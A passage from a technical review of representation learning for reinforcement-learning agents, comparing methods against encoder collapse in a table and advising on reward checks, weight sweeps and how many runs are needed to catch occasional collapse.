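| Spread constraint across episodes | Complete collapse, copies of one feature | Slow features that crowd out moving ones | Strong against complete collapse, though one group saw it in 5 of 10 runs |
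| Spread constraint within episodes | Encoding only the fixed background | Loss of facts that stay constant in an episode | Moderate: good for contrastive losses, mixed for SIGReg |
| Stop-gradient or slow target network | Drift towards complete collapse | Slow features, collapse when the predictor learns too slowly | Theorems for linear encoders, mixed results in large networks |
| Inverse dynamics | Loss of what the agent controls | Loss of everything else, no protection if the agent is idle | Strong for controllable factors, mostly in simulation |
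| Difference images | Loss of things that move | Noise, objects that rarely move | Promising, but from one group |
| Reward or value prediction | Merging situations with different rewards | Complete collapse until the agent finds a reward | A theorem for exact losses, small experiments |
| Reconstruction | Complete collapse | Loss of small objects, storage of irrelevant detail | Strong against complete collapse, mixed for control |
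| Curiosity reward | Inert policy | Encoder collapse, attraction to noise | Good in games and mazes, weaker with random distractors |
| Cost on a shortcut action | Satisfying the reward without doing the task | Other shortcuts, encoder collapse | One author, one small puzzle |

Inverse dynamics makes the representation encode the robot's own position, and a spread constraint across episodes can help it keep the identity of the room. Neither requires it to encode the ball. Difference images or measured ball positions would, and the measurements are safer if the ball is usually at rest.

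Behaviour needs a separate check before training starts, which is to calculate the stability reward for a policy that does nothing. If that reward is close to the maximum, the reward function needs a term that ranks the policies differently. Any action that satisfies the reward directly should carry a penalty large enough that using it at random yields no net reward.

The weights are worth tuning only after that, over several orders of magnitude. When Qiao and colleagues set the weight of their action loss to 0.05, 0.5, 5 and 10 on TwoRoom, success was 85.2%, 87.2%, 92.8% and 92.6%, so any value from 5 to 10 would have worked. The sweep should record the worst factor and the worst run as well as the averages. Sun and colleagues compared their encoder term, which switches off when the encoder varies enough, with a version that is always on. At their best weights, the two had almost the same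 success, 95.4% and 95.3%, but the worst run across all weights reached 91.2% with the term that switches off and 25.0% with the one that is always on.

Three runs per setting are common in this literature, but that is too few to rule out occasional collapse. If one run in ten collapses, there is a 73% chance that none of the three will. At that rate, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse. A team that can't do that many runs can monitor the probes during training and keep an earlier copy of the network.

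The chosen system then needs the full set of tests again, on goals and backgrounds that were not used to choose the weights. It also needs them whenever the policy has changed enough to collect different data, and after a longer run, because collapse can set in late.
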